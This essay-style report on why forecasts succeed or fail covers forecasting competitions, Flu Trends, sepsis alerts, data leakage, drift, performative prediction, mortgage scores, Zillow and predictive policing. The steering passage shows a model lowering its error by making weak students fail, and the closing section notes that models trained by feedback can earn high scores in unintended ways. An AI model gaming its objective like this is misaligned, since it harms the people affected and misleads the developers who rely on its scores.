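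Learned models are less reliable for weather unlike anything in their training data. In 2025, Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data. The model then underestimated such storms, although it did better when the data included equally strong ones from another ocean.

### The Makridakis competitions

Businesses and economists mostly have no equivalent of the equations of physics, so they forecast from a series of past numbers, such as monthly sales. Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported in 1979 that simple methods predicted such series about as well as sophisticated ones. According to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition*, statisticians said the results were impossible. Makridakis responded by organising public competitions. In most of them, entrants receive the earlier part of each series and forecast a later part that the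 organisers conceal.

| Competition | Number of series | Entries | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (1982) | 1,001 | 15 methods and nine variations | Complex methods were no more accurate than simple ones |
| M2 (1993) | 29 | 16 methods, some using human judgment | Knowledge of the business helped little |
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | 24 methods | Similar to the earlier results |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 | 61 methods | A hybrid of statistics and machine learning won |
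| M5 (2020) | 42,840 | 5,507 teams | Machine learning took the top places |

The simple method that did so well is exponential smoothing, which moves the last forecast part of the way towards the latest result:

next forecast = a × latest value + (1 − a) × last forecast

If a shop expected to sell 100 umbrellas, sold 120 and uses a = 0.3, its next forecast is 106. The method follows lasting changes while ignoring most of the noise. More complex methods can find patterns it misses, but on a short series they often fit the noise.

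Averaging several methods worked even better. If one method forecasts 110 and another 95, and the true figure is 100, their average misses by only 2.5. The gain is largest when the methods make different mistakes. In M4, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations, mostly of statistical methods (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018, *The M4 Competition*).

The preference for simple methods was never absolute. R-bloggers' *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* points out that the two best methods in the M3 competition were not obviously simple, though one of them, Theta, later turned out to be a form of exponential smoothing with a trend.

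The turning point was the M4 competition, won by Slawek Smyl of Uber. His method combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and was almost 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, an average of simple methods. But none of the six entries that used only machine learning beat that benchmark, and only one beat a naive forecast that essentially repeats the last value with a seasonal adjustment. Machine learning helped when someone had adapted it to the problem. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) notes that M4's top two entries learned from many series at once, whereas traditional methods treat each series separately.

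This cross-learning improved forecasts in M5, which used more than five years of daily sales at ten Walmart stores, along with prices, holidays and other useful information. A model trained on every product can predict that a new ice-cream flavour will sell well in July, even if that flavour has never been sold in summer. The winner, a South Korean undergraduate called YeonJun Im, averaged the forecasts of several models built from decision trees, which sort cases through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) reports a 22.4% improvement over the best benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing.

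Only 7.5% of teams beat that benchmark, and more than half did not even beat the forecast that tomorrow will be like today. The top 50 teams were about 40% more accurate than the benchmark on Walmart's total sales, but only 3% more accurate on individual products, where chance matters more. Kolassa (2021) adds in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* that Im's forecasts beat the benchmark on only 58.5% of the series.

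Kolassa, who worked at the software company SAP, also doubts that better forecasts save shops much money. A more accurate forecast is worth paying for only if it changes a decision. Suppose a shop will sell three bottles of olive oil next week and has none in stock. A forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six, but if the oil comes in boxes of eight, the shop orders one box either way.

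National productivity data look more like M1 than M5. The United States has a single official series with fewer than 80 annual figures. Economists can also use data from other countries, but only a few dozen have good records, and their economies often grow and slow at the same time.

### Pretrained models and language models in 2026

Developers have since used cross-learning on a much larger scale. TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, was trained on more than a trillion data points, including Wikipedia traffic and search trends. Without further training, it can forecast series that were not in its training data.

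Such a series is hard to find for a fair test. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a survey of 401 datasets that researchers had used to test 22 such models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any of the models' training data. Ebrahim and his co-authors therefore generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, such as seasonal sales and growth that levels off. They used these to compare TimesFM-3 with older methods, including ARIMA, which predicts each value from recent values and recent errors.

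Neither TimesFM-3 nor the older methods were best overall. TimesFM-3 was better at avoiding very poor results. For every process and series length, its average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, whereas every older method reached at least 2.2 times in at least one case. Most of ARIMA's worst results came from series with only two years of seasonal data. With at least four years, ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on one type of seasonal series.

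In a long forecast for a series that had grown and then settled near 200, TimesFM-3 wrongly predicted a fall to 128 over the next 48 steps. Two other pretrained models made similar mistakes. Repeating the recent values would have been much more accurate.

The test closest to forecasting economic growth used data from January 2025 to June 2026 for 101 American economic series. TimesFM-3, which was trained on a trillion data points, could not have memorised this data. ARIMA, a method from the 1970s, had the lowest average error, but the difference between it and TimesFM-3 was too small to be statistically clear. TimesFM-3 did worse partly because it projected that the interest-rate cuts of 2024 would continue much further than they did.

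Language models can also forecast one-off events, such as whether a government will fall by June, because they can read the news and reason about it. Researchers usually score these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that on its ForecastBench test, superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on such questions, scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up around November 2026. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the gap has probably narrowed and may have closed.

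All the questions in ForecastBench are about events that have not happened yet. Asking a language model to "predict" an election from three years ago is a poor test, because its training data may include the result.

### Failures without feedback

Google Flu Trends is a famous example of a failed prediction. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate from searches how many Americans had flu, about two weeks before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could publish figures from doctors. Its developers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the 45 terms that fitted best. With so many candidates, some terms will fit by accident. The developers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, for example, because it is popular in the same months as flu.

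Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the usual season. David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that it had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in early 2013, its estimate was more than twice the CDC's. They suspected that changes to Google's search page, such as suggesting related terms, had altered what people searched for. A simple projection from the CDC's older figures had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information, but Google had relied on them too heavily.

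A model that warns doctors of sepsis was similarly disappointing. Epic, a company that sells medical-records software, had supplied it to hundreds of American hospitals. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

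According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. About one alert in eight was correct.

Part of the gap with Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers thought Epic's definition, taken from billing codes, was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model's inputs also included whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Such an order often means the doctor already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by flagging cases the staff already suspected.

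This kind of error is called data leakage. During testing, a model gets information that it would not have in real use, so its results look better than they should. A 2023 survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to spread slowly, found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. Sometimes the same patient appears in both the training and test data. In other cases, researchers train on later years and test on earlier ones.

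Kapoor and Narayanan examined several papers claiming that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which leaked information about the answers into the test. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression.

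Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues avoided these mistakes and still got poor predictions. Their Fragile Families Challenge used a study that had followed 4,242 American families from a child's birth. They gave 160 teams almost 13,000 facts about each family, collected by the time the child was nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams saw the answers for half the families, and the organisers kept most of the remaining answers secret until the end.

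The organisers measured accuracy with

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model / squared errors of guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. In results published in 2020, the best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four facts about each family did nearly as well. The teams' forecasts were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that the teams had found most of the signal in the data. A larger study might have revealed more, but some of what determined the teenagers' outcomes had not yet happened when they were nine.

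### What reliable predictions have in common

Predictions from past data are reliable when there are many comparable past cases, outcomes arrive quickly, and the process that produces them stays much the same. AI's effect on growth meets none of these conditions.

| What people predict | Comparable past cases | Wait for the outcome | How stable the process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather this week | Decades of global records | Days | The physics does not change |
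| Loan repayment | Millions of loans | One or two years | Ranking is stable, but default rates follow the economy |
| Sales in a large store | Thousands of products over five years | One day | Fairly stable without promotions |
| Flu from searches | 1,152 data points | About two weeks | Search habits and flu strains change |
| Life at age 15 | About 2,100 families with known outcomes | Six years | Families' circumstances can change suddenly |
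| AI's effect on growth by 2030 | A few earlier technologies | Years, followed by revisions | AI itself changes every few months |

When outcomes are known quickly, forecasters can correct their mistakes and users can find out whom to trust. A meteorologist sees the outcomes of thousands of forecasts in the time it takes an economist to see the outcome of one four-year forecast.

None of this helps unless forecasts are tested fairly. In M5, 672 teams submitted at least one set of forecasts that beat the best benchmark, but only 415 chose such a set as their final entry. The organisers think that misleading scores on the practice data led many teams to choose badly. Testing on later data that nobody has seen prevents this, and comparing the result with a simple method shows whether a more complex one is worth using. Flu Trends would have failed such a comparison years before Google stopped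 publishing it in 2015.

The hardest condition to check in advance is whether the data contain enough signal, because a bad result can mean either a bad model or an unpredictable outcome. A competition can partly distinguish the two. When 160 teams using different methods all reach about the same low score, another method is unlikely to help, and better predictions would require different data. Scores that keep rising, as they have in weather forecasting, show that there was more signal to find.

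### Detecting drift and retraining

Even a model that passed an honest test can later suffer from distribution shift, which engineers call drift when it develops over time. The earliest sign is often a change in the inputs. Lenders compare the mix of new applicants with the mix the model learned from, using the population stability index:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

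Suppose that 50% of applicants used to have high scores, 30% medium and 20% low, and that the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is 0.24. Lenders usually treat anything below 0.1 as normal and anything above 0.25 as a large change, so they would investigate this shift.

Comparing predictions with outcomes is a better check than looking for changed inputs, because predictions can stay accurate when the inputs change and go wrong when the inputs look normal. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default, about 50 should default, and chance alone would rarely move the number by more than 14. Eighty defaults would be a clear warning, but the lender may have to wait a year for it. Hospitals got a much faster warning during the pandemic. Andrew Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model at 24 American hospitals rose by 43% in early 2020 while the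 number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off.

Retraining on recent data is often enough to keep predictions reliable if outcomes arrive faster than the world changes. Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou showed this with flu in 2015. They combined Google search data with the CDC's latest figures and retrained their model every week on the previous two years. The model soon gave less weight to search terms that stopped being useful, and it was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, which also relied on Google searches. After the criticism of its sepsis model, Epic changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to retrain the model on their own patients before using it.

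Choosing how much old data to keep involves a trade-off. Suppose a bakery's average sales rise by one loaf a day, individual days vary randomly by about ten loaves, and the baker forecasts tomorrow's average from the last n days. The typical squared error is

100 / n + ((n + 1) / 2)²

Using more days of data reduces the error from noise but increases the error from staleness. With one day of data, the forecast of the average is typically off by about ten loaves. With six days, the error falls to about five, but with thirty it rises to almost sixteen. Economists predicting how AI will affect productivity face a harder version of this choice, because the years since ChatGPT are few and noisy, and data from the decades before it describe an economy without such systems.

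Retraining cannot help after a sudden break until there is data from the new conditions. It also fails if the inputs no longer contain the information needed for the prediction, and it can make a model worse if the model's own outputs have affected the new data, as at the bakery that sold out by noon.

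## What happens when predictions change the outcome

Many predictions about people change what those people do, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. If a video site predicts that a clip will be popular and puts it on the front page, more people watch it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses these examples to show that a prediction can defeat itself or make itself come true.

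The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on any forecast with enough authority, and their actions would make it wrong.

### Can a published forecast still be right?

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in 1954, and Herbert Simon did so independently the same year. Suppose a pollster expects a candidate to win 60% of the vote if nobody publishes a poll. If she publishes 60%, some of the candidate's supporters think the race is won and stay home, and the candidate gets 54%. If she publishes 50%, they turn out and the candidate gets 58%. Since 60% is too high and 50% is too low, some forecast in between must be exactly right, as long as the result changes smoothly with the forecast. If the relationship is a straight line, that forecast is 55.7%.

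The general argument needs only one equation:

y = R(p)

Here p is the published forecast, y is the result, and R describes how people respond. Both p and y lie between 0 and 1, so on a graph the curve R starts on or above the diagonal line where the result equals the forecast, and ends on or below it. A continuous curve must touch that line somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication.

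The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that a forecaster can find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. The paper also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension to farm prices, where growers decide how much to plant based on the price they expect. If the published forecasts were imperfect, the price never reached its equilibrium.

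The curve can also jump. Suppose a government rescues a bank whenever the published chance that it will fail is 50% or more, and otherwise lets it fail. Any forecast of 50% or more is then wrong because the bank survives, and any lower forecast is wrong because the bank fails. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

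The effect of publishing a forecast also depends on how people react to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. If enough of them are hermits, a forecaster who could predict the outcome privately can also predict it publicly, even without knowing how many people will believe the forecast. If they are all trackers and believe the forecast completely, publishing it can make it come true even if it would otherwise have been wrong.

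Voters may follow the polls more than they do in the pollster's example. In the survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls*, people were more likely to vote for a party after learning that it was gaining in the polls, and there was no sympathy vote for parties that were losing. But Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that researchers disagree about how strong either effect is.

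### Relationships that fail once somebody relies on them

A government can change people's behaviour by acting on a pattern in past data, even if it publishes no forecast. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised economists for comparing policies using models fitted to past data. These models treated people's habits of spending, investing and setting prices as fixed. But people choose those habits partly according to what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the habits that economists estimated under the old one.

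One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. A seller who sees the price of her goods rise cannot tell at first whether her goods are in demand or all prices are rising. She therefore produces somewhat more whenever inflation is higher than she expected:

output above normal = a × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose a is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years. The records will show that each extra point of inflation went with 0.5% more output, and a model fitted to them will predict that 6% inflation raises output by 2%. A government that aims for 6% gets some of that extra output at first, but loses it once people expect 6%, and the inflation remains. a can also change. If government policy makes the general price level more erratic, sellers learn that a higher price is a poor sign of demand for their own goods, and they raise output less in response.

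Lucas wrote that for short-term forecasts his conclusion was "of only occasional significance", because habits usually change slowly and forecasters keep correcting their models for recent errors. One exception is an openly temporary tax increase, which changes spending habits at once. For policy, he recommended studying rules that the government announces and people understand, because only then can an economist hope to predict how people will adapt.

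In a well-known case, Bank of England economists estimated how much money people and firms hold at given incomes and interest rates. According to the Bank's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, one of them had concluded that such equations were accurate enough to be a useful guide for monetary policy. In September 1971 the authorities changed the rules for bank lending in a reform called Competition and Credit Control. The Bank's later *A transactions demand for money* describes how the equations then stopped forecasting with any accuracy.

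Charles Goodhart, who had worked on these equations, remarked at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a pattern found in past data usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his account, reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he says he meant the line as a humorous throwaway. He also considers whether the oil shock and property crash of 1973–74 would have disturbed the relationships anyway. But he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

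People now usually quote Goodhart's law in a broader form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, apply it wherever people optimise a system for a metric until improving the metric further is useless or harmful. A school that prepares its pupils only for the test, for example, can raise their scores without teaching them more. Performative prediction is a wider idea, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating it as Goodhart's law under a new name. The traffic app's forecast, for instance, changes the traffic even though nobody is trying to hit a target.

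### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Machine learning mostly ignored this problem until Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, a paper with the same main title as the later survey, gave it a mathematical form. Ordinary theory assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution D. They replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results when somebody uses a model with adjustable numbers θ. They then measure the model's error on the data that it brings about, which they call performative risk:

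PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with the cases z drawn from D(θ)

Suppose a video site predicts how many thousand people will watch a clip, and promotes the clip more if the prediction is higher. Without promotion, 10,000 people would watch. If θ is the prediction, the average audience in thousands is

10 + eθ

where e is the strength of the feedback. With e = 0.5, each extra thousand predicted viewers brings 500 real ones. The site starts with a prediction of 0, sees an audience of 10 and retrains its model to predict 10. It then promotes the clip accordingly and gets 15. Each retraining halves the remaining distance to 20, where the prediction is finally correct. If e is negative, as on a road that drivers avoid when they expect traffic, the predictions swing from side to side.

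| Feedback e | Predictions after each retraining, starting from 0 | Where they end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8 | Settle at 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.3 | Settle at 6.7 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Grow without limit |
| −1.2 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 | Swing more and more widely |

In practice, the patterns in the last two rows could not continue for long, because a clip eventually runs out of viewers and a road cannot have fewer than zero cars.

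A prediction is called performatively stable if retraining no longer changes it. Here the stable prediction is 10 / (1 − e), and repeated retraining reaches it if e is between −1 and 1. If e is 1.2, the stable prediction is −50, but retraining moves the prediction away from it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The number ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The number γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β measures how strongly a change in the data pulls the model away from that setting. For squared error in the video example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε must be less than 1. If any of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In the bank rescue example, it would alternate forever between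 predicting certain failure and certain survival.

Changing predictions in smaller steps sometimes helps them settle. Suppose a traffic service with e = −1.2 moves its prediction only halfway towards each new result, as exponential smoothing can do. Its predictions are then 5, 4.5 and 4.55, and they barely change after that. With e = 1.2, moving halfway slows the runaway growth but doesn't stop it.

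A stable model can still have a larger error than another model. Suppose that without any predictions, 70% of one group of students and 30% of another would pass a course. Suppose also that teachers give more attention to students with better forecasts, so that every ten points a forecast is above or below 50% moves the actual pass rate two points in the same direction. Retraining settles on forecasts of 75% and 25%, which match the actual pass rates. But forecasts of 83% and 17% have a slightly lower squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. These forecasts are too extreme, since the actual pass rates become 77% and 23%, but they make the students' results easier to predict by moving the pass rates further from 50%.

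Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing errors "steering", as opposed to "learning". In the example, the model improves its score by making weak students fail more often. A company that judges its model only by accuracy could reward steering without noticing.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct an artificial problem in which retraining settles on the worst possible model. They compare a stable model, one that retraining no longer changes, to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that contradicts them. A stable model always looks best on the data it brings about, because no other model was in use when those data were collected.

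### Accurate but useless

The 1954 proofs assumed that people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast, and they did not explain how to find the right forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a computer can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however abruptly people react. This result applies when predictions affect only the outcome, such as whether a patient falls ill, and not the facts used to make them.

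The method keeps a weighted total of its past errors, giving more weight to errors on similar cases and similar predictions. If outcomes have been higher than predicted, it raises the next prediction, looking for the value at which the weighted errors cancel out. After many rounds, it makes each new prediction with a rule drawn at random from those it has used. This randomness allows it to handle jumps. In the bank example, if a forecaster publishes slightly less than 50% half of the time and slightly more the other half, half of such banks will fail, which matches the average forecast.

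These forecasts are accurate in that they match outcomes on average, including within groups of similar cases, but they may still contain almost no information. Perdomo illustrates this with an event whose probability depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the true probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast, and if it is above 50%, one point lower. A forecaster who switches between 50% and a number just above it passes every reasonable test of this kind of accuracy, but has a squared error of 1/4, the same as forecasting 50% for every coin toss. A forecast of 0% would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would happen 1% of the time.

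A forecast of 100% would be just as accurate, because the event would then happen 99% of the time. If the event is a company's bankruptcy, the company survives under one forecast and almost certainly fails under the other, so a forecaster cannot choose which to publish on accuracy alone.

The method also needs many outcomes, because its error shrinks with the square root of their number, so making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. A video site can get that many in an afternoon, but an economist who forecasts annual growth gets one a year.

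### Separating feedback from other causes

A model may start to fail because the world changed for unrelated reasons, because the model was wrong all along, or because people reacted to its predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples in which these causes are hard to tell apart. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, nurses may follow up and prevent it, so the correct warning looks like a false alarm. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may stop life-saving treatment and make the prediction come true, so a dangerous model looks accurate.

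Ordinary drift checks do not solve this, because they detect that the data have changed but not why. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing the predictions on purpose. The method divides cases into groups, assigns each group a prediction regardless of the facts, and later swaps the predictions. If the mix of new cases changes with each swap, the predictions are causing the change. In simulations with 100,000 cases each, longer trials detected feedback more often, but the method raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) applies the same idea to predictions that change the outcome itself.

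A lender could run a simpler version. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges applicants more if it expects them to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose the bank's model predicts that 8% of a group will default, but 12% of those charged the higher rate do. The bank also charges a random sample of the same group the normal rate, and 9% of them default. The higher rate therefore caused three of the four percentage points by which defaults exceeded the prediction. The remaining point comes from a change in the economy or an error in the model. An error is more likely if the model's prediction was also a point too low on last year's held-out loans.

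Few organisations run such experiments, and hospitals often cannot do so ethically. Researchers usually have to separate the causes afterwards, using whatever comparisons the records allow.

### Mortgage scores before 2008

American lenders used to keep many of the mortgages they made. From the late 1990s they increasingly bundled them and sold them to investors, a practice called securitisation. The investors saw a few facts about each borrower, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house price, but not what a loan officer might learn in conversation, such as that the borrower expected to lose his job.

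An invented example shows how this could ruin a good model. Of all applicants with a score of 640, 80% have secure jobs and default 4% of the time, while 20% have insecure jobs and default 20% of the time. Lenders who keep their loans turn the second group away, so the records show a 4% default rate for this score. Lenders who can sell the loans to investors who look only at the score have little reason to ask about jobs. They lend to everyone, and 7.2% of the borrowers default. The applicants are the same and their scores are still correct, but a model based on the earlier records would predict that only 4% default.

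Rajan, Seru and Vig found this pattern in subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued between 1997 and 2006. As securitisation grew, lenders increasingly based interest rates on the information they reported to investors, and the rates became worse at predicting default. The older models underestimated defaults most among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most. A general economic decline would not obviously concentrate the errors in that group, so this is good evidence that the lenders' behaviour contributed.

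Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Seru and Vig made a sharper comparison in 2010. Lenders could sell loans more easily if the borrower's credit score was at least 620, although a borrower with 621 is hardly safer than one with 619. Among loans with little documentation, those just above that cutoff defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than those just below it. Both groups faced the same house prices and economy, so those conditions can't explain the difference.

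Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman disputed the explanation in 2014. They found a similar jump in defaults at 620 among large loans, where securitisation did not jump, and argued that lenders used the score to decide which applicants to examine more closely. Even if they are right and securitisation was less to blame, lenders' use of the score had still changed its relationship to default, because borrowers just below 620 had passed a stricter check.

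Feedback caused only part of the disaster. House prices fell by more than a quarter from their peak, which left many borrowers owing more than their homes were worth. For a model of individual borrowers, the fall in prices was mostly ordinary distribution shift, though easy lending had helped push prices up. Rating agencies also gave too little weight to the possibility of prices falling across the whole country at once, which would have been an error even if no lender had changed its behaviour.

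### Zillow's house-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, is known for its automatic estimates of what houses are worth. In 2018 it began buying houses, planning to renovate them lightly and resell them within months. It therefore had to predict each house's resale price.

In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. It then reduced the recorded value of its houses by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each one it still owned, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. In November it announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

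Zillow's purchases probably did little to move prices nationally, since they made up only about 0.6% of American home sales that quarter, though they could have had more effect in the few cities where it bought most. The more important feedback came from which owners accepted its offers. Suppose Zillow's estimates are right on average but typically miss by 5% in either direction, and owners know what their houses are worth. Only owners whose houses Zillow has overvalued accept, so it overpays by an average of 4% on the houses it buys, or $16,000 on a $400,000 house.

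A test on all house sales would not reveal this problem, because the model makes no systematic error on houses in general. But the houses Zillow ends up buying are the ones it has overvalued. In practice, owners are less certain what their homes are worth, and some will accept a low price for a quick sale, so the loss should be smaller than in the example. A company can also learn from its resales and lower its offers.

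Zillow seems to have done the opposite. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers added to the algorithm's prices in 2021 to win more houses. If Zillow raised every offer in the example by 3%, the share of owners who accept would rise from 50% to 73%, and the average overpayment would rise from 4% to 5.3%. Raising the offers was a business decision, so the forecasts should not be blamed for it.

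The market also changed, which was ordinary distribution shift. House prices rose extremely fast in the spring of 2021 and more slowly from late summer, so a model that projected the spring's increases forward would have been too optimistic. Opendoor, a competitor, faced the same slowdown and the same problem with owners who accept only generous offers, but it bought about 15,000 houses that quarter and lost only $57 million. This suggests that Zillow's own pricing and its decision to expand so quickly caused much of its losses. Opendoor later lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates jumped.

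### Predictive policing

Some police forces have sent patrols to places where software predicted crimes would happen. The software is usually trained on police records, which depend partly on where the police have been.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records show 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. The police send their only spare patrol to the district with more recorded crime, where it discovers five crimes a month that nobody would have reported. After a year the records show 71 crimes in that district and 10 in the other. Software using these records would then predict with high confidence that the first district has more crime, even though the two have the same amount.

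Crimes that residents report weaken this effect. If residents of each district also report 20 crimes a month, the totals after a year are 311 and 250. The records still exaggerate the difference between the districts, but the first now has 55% of recorded crime instead of 88%. The feedback should therefore be strongest for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and weaker for burglary, which victims usually report.

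Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated the problem in 2016 by applying the published method of PredPol, a leading supplier, to drug crimes recorded in Oakland, California. Surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the method would have sent police mainly to areas where they had already made many drug arrests. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols increased recorded crime in the places they visited, the method predicted even more crime there.

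The uneven starting records in Oakland were biased training data, because they existed before the software had sent police anywhere. Only the further rise in the simulation was feedback. PredPol also said that it did not use its software to predict drug crimes, so the study shows only what could happen.

In a model that Danielle Ensign and colleagues published in 2018, the police choose one of two districts each day with a probability equal to its share of recorded crime, and add to the records only what they find there. They proved that this feedback loop eventually sends practically all of the patrols to the district with more crime, even if the difference is slight. They correct this by giving a discovered crime less weight if the police were likely to be in that district anyway, so that the records approach the true crime rates.

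Patrols can also create feedback in the other direction. If they deter crime, as police want them to, fewer of the predicted crimes occur, which makes the prediction less accurate. George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had founded PredPol, tested its method in a randomised trial in Los Angeles, giving officers maps from the software on some days and from human analysts on others. The software's maps predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' maps, and in 2015 the researchers reported that patrols based on the software's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%.

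Some predictions were simply bad. The news site The Markup compared 23,631 predictions the company made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 with later crime reports, and fewer than 100 matched. Deterrence cannot explain this, because the predictions were for places the police had not patrolled at the time, and a police captain said the department had hardly used the software. Without that information, the company could have argued that its warnings had prevented the crimes.

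### When feedback is harmless, weak or stabilising

Feedback occurs only when somebody sees a prediction, acts on it and can change the outcome. Otherwise, the methods that work for weather forecasting work here too. A lender who tests a new credit score on old loans without using it to make decisions gets a fair test, although the records include only people who received loans. Feedback begins when the lender uses the score and borrowers or loan officers learn what it rewards.

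Weak feedback usually does little harm. If e is 0.05 in the video example, a site that ignores feedback predicts 10 and gets 10.5, and retraining once removes nearly all of the error. Forecasters also have little ability to steer outcomes when feedback is weak. If the teachers responded to forecasts only a tenth as strongly, the stable forecast for the stronger group of students would be 70.4% and the one with the lowest error 70.8%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the distance between a stable model and the best one is at most proportional to ε, the strength of the feedback.

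Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performative Learning Theory* that a model can look reliable when tested on its own users and still fail with new ones. For example, an app's existing users may behave as it predicts while the wider public does the opposite. They find that the more a model's predictions change the world, the less the model can learn from it, though retraining on data the model has distorted can sometimes improve the guarantees about its accuracy for new users.

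Self-defeating feedback can make the outcome steadier. Suppose something unexpected raises the 10 in the formula to 12, and the forecaster retrains until the predictions settle. Without feedback, the outcome rises by 2. With e = −0.5 it rises by 1.3, because the higher forecast discourages some people. With e = 0.5, when feedback is self-reinforcing, it rises by 4. A warning of heavy traffic is self-defeating when it persuades some drivers to leave later, while a rumour that a bank is in trouble is self-reinforcing.

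Some forecasts of AI's economic effects probably influence the outcomes they predict more than others. Forecasts of output per hour should have little direct effect on how well people work with the tools they already have. A clerk, for example, does not process claims faster because an economist predicted it. Investors do act on forecasts, so forecasts can change spending on data centres much more.

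## AI systems trained on recorded data and AI systems trained by feedback

Training by feedback only partly explains why some AI behavior is hard to predict. Developers can predict a model's average score whether it is trained on real-world records or by feedback, but they can do so much further ahead for training on records. They cannot predict particular skills or habits well in either case. Training by feedback adds another difficulty, because a model can earn a high score in ways its developers never intended.

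### Two stages of training

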